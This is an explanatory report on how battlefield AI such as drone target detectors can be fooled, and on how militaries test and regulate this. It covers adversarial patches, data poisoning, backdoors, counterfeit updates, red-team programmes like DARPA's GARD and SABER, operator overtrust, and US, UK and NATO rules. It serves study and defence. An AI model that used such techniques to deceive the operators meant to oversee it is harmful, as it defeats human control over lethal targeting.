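An operator with a clear picture and a few seconds to spare will probably notice when a patch has made the detector label a bus as a tank, but may not recognize a good dummy vehicle. If the drone has a false position, the operator's map also shows it in the wrong place. If the detector misses a vehicle, an operator in charge of 20 drones has no particular reason to check that image.

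An operator often has too little time to intervene. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers the last 300 metres to its target in ten seconds. On the tactical radios in the Portuguese prototype, a message and its reply took almost a second. That leaves the operator about nine seconds to notice the alarm, understand the picture and decide. If the enemy jams the link, the operator can't intervene at all.

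*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) traces such failures through an imaginary air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. If controllers can't understand a recommendation in time, they may start to ignore the system, or follow it without understanding it. The paper offers a method of analysis, not measurements, but operators could easily react either way to a monitor whose alarms are false nine times out of ten.

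Too many requests for help can also overwhelm the operators. If 20 drones each send a request every five minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, then four requests arrive every minute and create two minutes of work. A single operator would fall further and further behind.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a similar problem for Waymo's robotaxis when it darkened traffic lights across the city. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delays. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. Nobody had attacked the cars.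 Each request was sensible, but they came all at once because the whole fleet follows the same rules, as a fleet of drones would.

Even an operator with enough time may trust the machine too much. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had people decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to say how one of them had been marked. A robot gave a second opinion, which they didn't know was random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

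| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Looking human made little difference, since even a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65% of the time.

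Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and the participants weren't military staff. They also had to rely on a fading memory of the marking, whereas an operator can usually look at the target again. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it, so a clear picture would probably reduce the effect. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

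A common proposal is to have people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task, but their own participants had already committed to an answer and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. To check a detector properly, an operator probably also needs evidence that didn't come through the detector, such as the unmarked picture or a view from another drone.

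## How are these weapons tested against a deliberate opponent?

Before commanders can rely on a drone's detector, monitors and fallback controller, someone has to test them together. The ordinary method is to run many trials in conditions like those expected in service and count the failures. If the drone fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is

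$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If a weapon's failure rate is above 0.99%, the chance that it completes 300 trials without a failure is below 5%. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in those 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent, which was a problem with the decal photographs too. Ten passes over the same vehicle on each of 30 flights may amount to only 30 trials, which would make the limit 9.5%.

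Even a perfectly run test covers only the conditions that the testers sampled, and an opponent can choose others. Suppose the detector always misses a tank when low sun shines through one kind of net, and these conditions occur on 0.2% of flights. There is a 55% chance that 300 random test flights would never include them.

Testers therefore also need an AI red team, specialists who play the opponent and look for such weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the attacks fail, there may still be weaknesses that the team didn't find with the time, money and access it had.

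### GARD's shared test bench

DARPA's GARD programme, which dealt with deception of AI, tried to make such tests repeatable. Existing defences were brittle because they focused on individual attacks and were poorly tested, according to Pentagon budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. DARPA (2021) announced a set of public tools from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google.

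The main tool, Armory, is a virtual test bench. A tester loads a defence, chooses a scenario and runs known attacks, then changes the scenario to see whether the result holds. A second team can repeat the test to check the results. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that began outside GARD. ART covers evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model from its answers) and inference (working out facts about its training data). The release also included APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches.

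Google contributed a collection of defences that are known to be broken. Each represents a common idea, and researchers can practise finding its flaw before they evaluate their own work. This practice is useful because many of the failed defences described earlier had passed their developers' own tests. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared the approach with cryptography, where methods improved because outsiders could attack them.

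In March 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said the agency had given some GARD tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for military use. He didn't name the tools. GARD was ending by then. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025.

A defence that does well on Armory has withstood a library of attacks run on a computer. This is a sensible minimum for a weapon's detector, but it does not test how an enemy would gain access or whether the attack would survive weather, movement and a second sensor.

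### SABER takes the test outdoors

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to fill that gap. Its programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers know various ways to attack AI but haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine them to cause real harm. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he criticises earlier work for being "overly focused on the model" and neglecting the rest of the pipeline.

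The Pentagon has a standard sequence for testing cybersecurity. Testers study the requirements and how an attacker could get in, work with the developer to find flaws, and then attack the system as an enemy would. DARPA told prospective bidders in March 2025 that nothing equivalent existed for AI. It said the Pentagon had no suitable test ground or tools, and that none of its organisations had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

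SABER divides the work among three technical teams:

- Team 1 consists of contractors who develop tools for the red team. One of them combines the tools into a single kit.
- Team 2 consists of developers who lend their existing AI systems for testing.
- Team 3 consists of government specialists, for example from national laboratories, who plan the exercises, carry out the attacks and measure the effects.

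Teams 1 and 3 together form the red team, so the people who measure the damage also share in the red team's score. This is a reason to have someone outside the teams check the results.

The 24-month programme begins with four months of preparation, followed by two nine-month exercises and two months for wrapping up. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the later ones.

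| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Movement | Fairly predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
| Red team's aim | Slow the vehicle down | Make missions fail |
| Measure | Average speed on the way to a goal | Success rate in reconnaissance or strike missions |

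DARPA chose two very different systems, hoping that methods that work on both will carry over to others. Both systems already exist and could enter service within one to three years.

### No keys in advance

The red team gets no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights before it attacks, so gaining access is part of the test. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the developers also might not train on data that the red team has poisoned.

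The same document says that the red team will receive general information about each system and that the experiments will cover white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. This seems slightly inconsistent with the promise of no access in advance. DARPA probably means that the red team normally starts without access and that some runs will relax this rule to measure the difference. That comparison could be SABER's most useful result for defenders. If attacks work almost as well without the weights, anti-tamper hardware is less useful, whereas a large difference would show how much an army loses when the enemy captures a drone.

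SABER counts only effects that pass through the AI. It excludes direct takeovers of a vehicle's steering and cyberattacks on the developers' command posts. A system could therefore do well in SABER and still have an unsigned command link. The programme also concentrates on models that interpret sensor data rather than generative ones, and bidders could assume that each vehicle or drone operates alone, not in a swarm. The tests include a human supervisor, whose decisions count towards the result.

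The failure rate does not distinguish between a strike drone that misses its tank and one that hits a bus, because both have failed their mission. To learn whether an opponent can make a weapon attack the wrong people, testers would have to record attacks on wrong targets separately.

### Performance, time and cost

DARPA scores the red team with a formula that it calls AI red team effectiveness:

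$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and set the importance of each term. A quick, cheap attack that greatly reduces performance makes all three terms small and the score high.

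If an attack slows the ground vehicle from 10 to 6 metres a second, $P$ is 0.6. If $T$ is 0.4, $C$ is 0.2, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the score is 1 / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05), or about 2.2.

The red team's targets are to beat its baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. In the example, the team could reach the 40% target by slowing the vehicle to 3.4 metres a second in the same time and at the same cost. It could also leave the vehicle's speed at 6 metres a second and cut $T$ to 0.06 and $C$ to 0.025. Both attacks raise the score by 40%, but only the first does more damage. Attacks that need fewer resources matter because an enemy can use them more often, but readers of SABER's results will need the score's three parts as well as the total.

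The published definitions also differ. The slides for bidders divide the drone's mission *failure* rate under attack by its success rate without an attack. Taken literally, that would make $P$ rise, and the score fall, as the attack got better. The call for proposals avoids this problem by using the same performance measure in the numerator and denominator. The slides also call the inverse of the score a proxy for security risk, although that inverse gets smaller as attacks become more effective.

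A week of flying may not be enough to measure small improvements. If a drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 10 of 20 with one, its success rate has dropped by 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 58 points. A 10% rise in the score could easily go undetected with so few missions. Speed is a better measure for detecting small changes because each run gives a number rather than just a pass or fail.

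Any improvement in the red team's results will also be hard to explain, because by month nine the team will have both new tools and eight months' experience with the same system. Testers could separate the two effects by having the experienced team repeat some runs with the old tools, or by having a new team use the new ones.

### Contracts, but no public results

BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin received one worth up to $4.7 million the same month, according to HigherGov's contract listing *HR001126CE029*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks. The three contracts total at most about $12.6 million.

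Making the tested systems more robust is outside SABER's scope. DARPA says the programme is interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the developers. Someone else has to pay for the repairs and then test them. The announcements can still give the impression that these companies are building defences, because BAE's contract appeared under a headline about defending military AI and Kitware says it will develop techniques to protect against attacks.

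No SABER results appear to be public yet. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. If the 24 months began with the February contracts instead, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until about November 2027. Detailed figures may never appear, because participants need a secret-level clearance and DARPA must approve every publication. So people outside the programme still can't use SABER field data to support claims that battlefield AI is easy or hard to fool.

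### RACER as a likely test vehicle

DARPA hasn't publicly confirmed which ground vehicle the red team will attack. RACER, the agency's off-road driving programme, is a plausible candidate, though the evidence is circumstantial. One prospective bidder assumed in a question that it would be RACER, and DARPA answered without correcting this. Bidders also had to budget for four trips to Seattle, where Overland AI, one of RACER's spin-off companies, grew out of a University of Washington laboratory.

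RACER began in 2021 and produced driving software that works on any vehicle with suitable sensors and doesn't need a route mapped in advance. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes its final trials. In October 2025, army engineers used a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through a minefield. A month later, soldiers who play the enemy at the National Training Center in California sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise.

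The software has since moved closer to weapons. Campbell and Slayton (2026) report in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that four RACER vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026. One climbed a hill using satellite images and stopped when it detected a possible target. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. A human operator, who could review what the vehicles had found, still decided whether to strike with an explosive drone. The U.S. command in Europe had asked for the demonstration to explore whether such vehicles could scout ahead of troops.

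Demonstrations like this can show what a system might be useful for, but they provide very little evidence of reliability. By the formula at the start of this section, one successful run is compatible at 95% confidence with any failure rate up to 95%.

If the red team attacks RACER, testers should report accidents along with speed. The software compares what it observes with what it expects, and DARPA explains that it becomes more cautious when the scene is ambiguous, much as a human driver slows down for traffic cones. An opponent could therefore slow the vehicle just by making the ground look odd. In SABER, this would count as a loss of performance even if slowing down was the right thing to do, although it would be worse if the vehicle kept its speed and drove into a ditch.

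### A shared catalogue of threats

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, helps red teams decide what to try and helps developers see what a red team left out. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the U.S. government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of hacking methods. ATLAS grew out of a list that MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published in 2020.

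The catalogue groups attacks by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gathering information, gaining access to a model or causing harm. Under each goal, it lists the known methods, with case studies and possible countermeasures. Every method has its own identifier, so if a British laboratory and an American contractor both report tests of the same entry, they can be fairly sure they mean the same kind of attack, even if one calls it "poisoning" and the other "data manipulation".

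For the strike drone, a test team could go through its pipeline from the data store to the onboard computer and mark each relevant entry as tested, not tested or not applicable. The gaps are often the most useful part because they show the buyer what to test next. For example, if a report covers false inputs thoroughly but has nothing on the model store, the buyer can test the model store next.

Ticking off every technique in ATLAS still proves little, because a brief attempt counts the same as a month of skilled work, and ATLAS doesn't give the probability that an attack will work against a particular weapon. Most of its case studies come from civilian software and laboratory research, so it is weaker on how an army would use nets, decoys and terrain. It also can't include methods nobody has published. It works best as a minimum set of tests, with a red team that is free to go beyond it.

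### When a retrained model needs another test

RACER's program manager says that retraining a model for new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. At that pace, developers could produce about 90 versions in the three months between two SABER experiments, and red teams would never test most of them.

A test result belongs to one set of weights, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a retrained model. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires regression tests after a change, meaning that testers repeat earlier tests to check that nothing critical to safety has got worse, with automated tools where feasible. How much more to repeat depends on what has changed:

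| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Only the detection threshold | Missed targets and false alarms, mostly from recorded scores |
| Weights, through retraining or compression | Accuracy, backdoor checks, and attacks designed for the new weights |
| Camera or processor | Image quality, speed, and the whole system in flight |
| Region or type of target | Accuracy and attacks under the new conditions |
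| Nothing, but the enemy has captured a drone | Attacks by a red team that has the weights |

The last row is easy to forget, because the drone itself is exactly as it was when it passed.

Testers don't always need 300 new flights to find out whether an update has made things worse. They can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and look only at the ones where the versions disagree. If the new version is worse on 10 of 12 such scenes and better on two, the chance of a result at least that bad is about 2% when the versions are really equally good:

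$$\frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 1.9\%$$

This comparison is fast enough to run on every update, but the recorded attacks target the old version. A new version may pass only because the patterns no longer fit its weights, just as patterns made for conventional networks did little to vision-language models. Testers therefore also have to generate new attacks against the new weights, which a computer can do overnight with tools like ART. It would be sensible to run these automated checks on every version and keep the outdoor red team for larger changes, such as a new base model, sensor or region. Between those changes, a developer could send the red team a few versions chosen at random, so that nobody knows in advance which ones it will attack.

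### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments publish principles for testing military AI more readily than methods or results. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for testing the safety, security and robustness of each application within a well-defined use and throughout its life, which implies retesting after updates. The 2024 revision adds plans for an alliance-wide testing network that would draw on existing national test centres. Neither document sets an acceptable failure rate or specifies how much effort a member's red team should put into its attacks.

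Britain has comparable rules in JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. In a 2023 joint trial in England, British, American and Australian teams retrained models during flight and exchanged them between the three countries' systems. The trial was a technical success, but a red team has no time to retest a model that changes in flight. Later that year, the three countries held the TORVICE trial in South Australia, which tested autonomous ground vehicles against electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation. TORVICE is probably the closest public counterpart to SABER's first exercise. The governments described its aims but released few measurements, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

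It's impossible to tell from public sources whether China tests its autonomous weapons against a deliberate opponent, or how well the weapons perform. The Chinese military publishes far less about its trials than the Pentagon does. In a 2021 position paper for a UN weapons conference, China called for better safety assessment of military AI and for weapons that stay under human control, but it didn't describe any test procedure.

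## What do the rules require, and are they followed?

Governments can order weapons developers to use these defences and tests, recommend them, or leave the choice to the developer. An act of Congress binds the Pentagon. A Pentagon directive binds its staff, but the department's leaders can rewrite it or grant waivers. Strategies, technical guidance and many memos only make recommendations. The United States publishes more of its rules on autonomous weapons than most countries, but no public US rule appears to set a maximum failure rate for a weapon under attack.

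### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive doesn't define "adaptive". If the word means what it does in security research, testing a detector only against recorded attacks designed for an older model isn't enough.

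Its main security duties are:

- Developers must make the AI in a weapon resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing".
- They must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the harm an intruder or an unintended strike could cause.
- A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator.
- Testers must carry out repeated cyber tests and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data.
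- The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

These duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The strike drone in the running example, which selects its own targets, also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Two of them are the same both times, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, the officials must verify that the tests account for possible enemy actions.

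Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles. If an operator always picks the target, as with the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves only at the end of the flight, no senior official has to check whether the drone resists adversarial patches or counterfeit updates. A drone that can also pick targets itself counts as autonomous.

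A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so someone has to judge whether a weapon with a retrained detector needs a new approval. An unmodified drone keeps its approval even if the enemy has captured one and can now design much better countermeasures. The duty to monitor should cover that case, but it leads to more tests, not another senior review.

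In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The testing requirements still apply, but senior officials no longer check that they were met.

The directive also has gaps. It doesn't apply to mines or unarmed drones, although a sea mine may wait for months with an outdated model and an unarmed drone may run the same detector as an armed one. It lists infiltration of the supply chain as a possible cause of failure but doesn't mention poisoned training data, backdoors or model signing. Developers must "minimize" failures, and the directive defines "minimize" as reducing unintended strikes to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

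### The revision ordered for 2026

The Pentagon last changed the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

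The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the system's intended operating conditions. Read literally, this is a high standard for a learned model, because its performance can drop when inputs differ from its training data (distribution shift).

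The passage most relevant to counterfeits requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers both an enemy's counterfeit update and a supplier's well-meant but unannounced one. Contracts can deter suppliers from making unapproved changes, but stopping an enemy requires technical measures such as signature checks on the drone.

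The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. DARPA told SABER bidders that the Pentagon lacked a test ground, and this range could provide one. Agencies have to follow the memorandum, but it gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

### What Congress ordered

The U.S. Congress ordered a cybersecurity policy for all the Pentagon's AI in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025. The policy must address threats including model tampering, supply-chain attacks, harmful code hidden in model files and the copying of models through their answers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

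The list of threats seems to have been written with language models in mind. It includes prompt injection and jailbreaks, which manipulate a chatbot through its input text, but not adversarial patches, decoys or false navigation signals. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add these threats to the policy.

Counterfeit parts and data poisoning appear in a different provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a summary for legislators, mistakenly places both in section 1512. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover a system's code, weights, training data and evaluation software, which make up most of the AI pipeline. It must also address insider threats, tampering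 and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The duty reaches contractors in three steps:

1. The Pentagon writes the framework, as far as possible as an extension of existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which assesses how well defence contractors protect sensitive information on their computers.
2. It changes its contract rules, or takes similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework.
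3. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon then have to meet the requirements that apply to their work.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Until the Pentagon changes its contract rules, section 1513 binds the secretary of defense but creates no new duty for the company that trains the drone's detector. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development.

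Linking the extension to certification is convenient because contractors already know the scheme. But a contractor can protect its computers perfectly and still train a detector on poisoned images from a public dataset. The extension will therefore need requirements for the training data, such as provenance records.

It isn't clear how strict the rules will be for small weapons. The framework has to give priority to the most capable AI systems, and a cheap drone's vehicle detector is unlikely to be one of them. But the requirements must also be proportional to the national security risk if someone steals or tampers with the AI, and that risk should be high for a detector that selects targets.

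The Congressional Research Service describes three other relevant provisions:

- Section 1533 creates a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. It will include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, as well as compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles.
- Section 1532 bans AI from certain companies, including China's DeepSeek, and from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers.
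- Section 1507 stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a specified certification.

The ban in section 1532 works only if the buyer can tell where a model came from. If a contractor adapts a banned model and delivers it under a new name, the buyer needs provenance records or a fingerprint test to find out.

A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires development teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help trace a fault in flight software that an AI tool had written. The instruction doesn't appear to require the same records for the data used to build a weapon's own detector.

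### Were the 2026 deadlines met?

The act and the presidential memorandum set several deadlines that have now passed:

| Deadline in 2026 | What was due | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Department-wide AI security policy (section 1512) | No policy issued under this section appears to be public |
| 16 June | Progress report to Congress on the procurement framework (section 1513) | Publication not required |
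| 31 August | Report to Congress on the Pentagon's AI security practices (section 1512) | Publication not required |
| 3 September | Revised Directive 3000.09 | No revised text appears to be public |
| 3 October | Common AI security practices and standard test methods for national security agencies | Officials review them before any publication |

The missing directive is the strongest sign of a delay, because the Pentagon posted the 2023 version online. The two reports to Congress may have arrived on time without the public knowing. The test methods may never be fully public, since the details would also help an opponent.

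Incident reporting, which would let investigators compare failures across units, is also unfinished. The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include responses to adversarial attacks, but the published text doesn't use the term anywhere else. A classified annex may cover it. The fiscal 2027 defence bill includes a separate proposal on AI incident reporting, which creates no duty unless the bill becomes law. The previous year's act didn't become law until December.

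### What the auditors found

GAO, the audit office of Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026 of how the Pentagon applies its own tenets for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that the auditors surveyed ten officials involved in ten of more than 300 AI projects, including weapons. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operation. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

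These numbers don't show how many of the ten projects an enemy could deceive. The tenets cover much more than security, including department-wide oversight and cooperation with allies on international norms. A project could depart from them because of how it is managed and still have a robust detector. The fact that six teams had identified risks isn't necessarily bad either, since a team that finds risks may be in a better position than one that hasn't looked.

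The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to verify, before approving an autonomous weapon for service, that monitoring is in place for changes in its surroundings, inputs and use. However, some of the ten projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the three answers don't prove a breach. The sample is also small. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, the 95% confidence interval for three out of ten would be 7% to 65%.

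The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo isn't a department instruction, though people working on AI at the Pentagon understood it to be important. Most of the surveyed officials had taken at least initial steps to follow it.

Part of the responsible-AI programme is binding through Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI and relies on that plan for its definition of "robust AI". Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report, states that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026. About 55% were complete, compared with a target of 76% for fiscal 2025. According to the post, officials had counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether responsible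 AI was being put into practice.

The division that supports this work was authorised to have ten staff in 2023 but had only three in February 2026. GAO thinks the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the other posts. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head is responsible under Directive 3000.09 for guidance on testing the AI in autonomous weapons. The office has other staff, so the shortage doesn't mean that three people oversee all the Pentagon's AI security.

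GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staffing problem and clarify the responsibilities and meeting schedule of its AI oversight body. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, too soon to tell whether the department will act. However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth indicated its leaders' priorities in January, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

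### Hacking and data spoofing in international law

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. In 2019, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, adopted 11 guiding principles from its expert group on autonomous weapons. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists could obtain the weapons.

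The principle is a political commitment, not a legal duty, and a state can comply by considering safeguards, even if it then decides against them. The principle also does not define "data spoofing". The term clearly covers a false navigation signal and probably covers a poisoned training picture, but it less obviously covers a painted vehicle.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, binds the states that have joined the protocol. When a state develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

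Lawyers normally judge a weapon by its expected use, not by every conceivable misuse. Even if enemy deception could be called misuse, reviewers who ignore it judge the weapon under conditions it won't meet, because every army at war tries to deceive its opponent. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target. If a few marks on a bus reliably make a detector classify it as a tank, the reviewer needs to know how easily an enemy could exploit this. The law doesn't specify an error rate at which such a weapon becomes unlawful.

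An enemy who disguises buses as military vehicles also breaks the law by endangering civilians. Under the protocol, the side with the drone must still do everything feasible to verify its targets.

The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a completed review before it is fielded. The Pentagon is now speeding up such reviews for weapons that counter drones. Under new rules described in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of a Pentagon announcement, legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. The services also won't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material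 change creates a new risk.

A ten-day review may be enough for a simple weapon with complete test data. A weapon with a learned model raises the harder question of whether retraining counts as a material change, since earlier test results don't automatically apply to the new weights. If developers retrain a model every day, as RACER's developers can, the version under review may be out of date before the review ends.

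The convention's expert group has been working on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons to present at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Even if they agreed on a new protocol, it would create duties only for the states that later joined it.

### Britain and NATO

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it is legally required to carry out Article 36 reviews. JSP 936, its directive on dependable military AI, is internal policy that Ministry of Defence teams have to follow, much like Directive 3000.09 in the United States. JSP 936 covers military AI in general, whereas the American directive applies only to weapons and has a special approval process for autonomous ones.

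Britain and the United States describe the human role in similarly flexible terms. Since 2022, British policy has rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", while the American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase requires a person to approve every strike, so a developer in either country can't assume that an operator will notice when the detector has been fooled.

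There is less public evidence on whether British teams follow their rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice, but it comes from the ministry's own senior officers for responsible AI. GAO works for Congress, so it can publish findings that are unwelcome to the Pentagon.

NATO's 2021 strategy commits its members to six principles for military AI, including lawfulness, reliability and governability (the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off). These are also political commitments, and each member decides how to put them into national rules. The joint supply-chain guidance of March 2026 is only a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act binds companies but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

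A company that sells the same drone to several allies may face different security requirements in each country. A buyer can reduce the problem by writing specific requirements into the contract, such as digitally signed models, records of the training data and tests by an independent red team. The supplier then has to meet them even if the national rules only recommend them.

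## How much do these weaknesses matter in war?

No public rule sets a maximum failure rate for a weapon under attack, so each government has to decide how much risk of failure it will accept. Some critics would keep learned models out of weapons until researchers can defend them. Others regard attacks on military AI as a familiar security problem with higher stakes. Still others worry most about how hostile states would react when a weapon goes wrong.

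### The case for waiting

In 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy can influence its inputs, until researchers understand such attacks better and can defend against them. Militaries that followed this advice would not use machine learning for target selection, fire control or most command and intelligence work, but could still use it for logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity.

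Eight years later, researchers still haven't met that condition. The best hardened model mislabels about a quarter of attacked images, even on a benchmark of tiny pictures. EFF also points out that financial and communications networks can generally recover from a chain of failures, whereas weapons that fail together may do permanent harm. Opponents of autonomous weapons say that because no person checks the target first, nobody may notice a deception until after the strike.

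However, an enemy can try to fool any sensor on a battlefield, including a soldier's eyes. A transmitter that imitates a radar could probably lure even the Harpy drone, which doesn't need a learned model. Before rejecting a detector because an enemy can fool it, an army has to ask whether a weapon that uses it would kill more of the wrong people than the weapon or soldier the army would otherwise use. No public test appears to have compared them when an enemy is trying to fool them. The argument for waiting is strongest when civilians are nearby and nobody could stop a mistaken strike in time.

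### Old weaknesses, larger consequences

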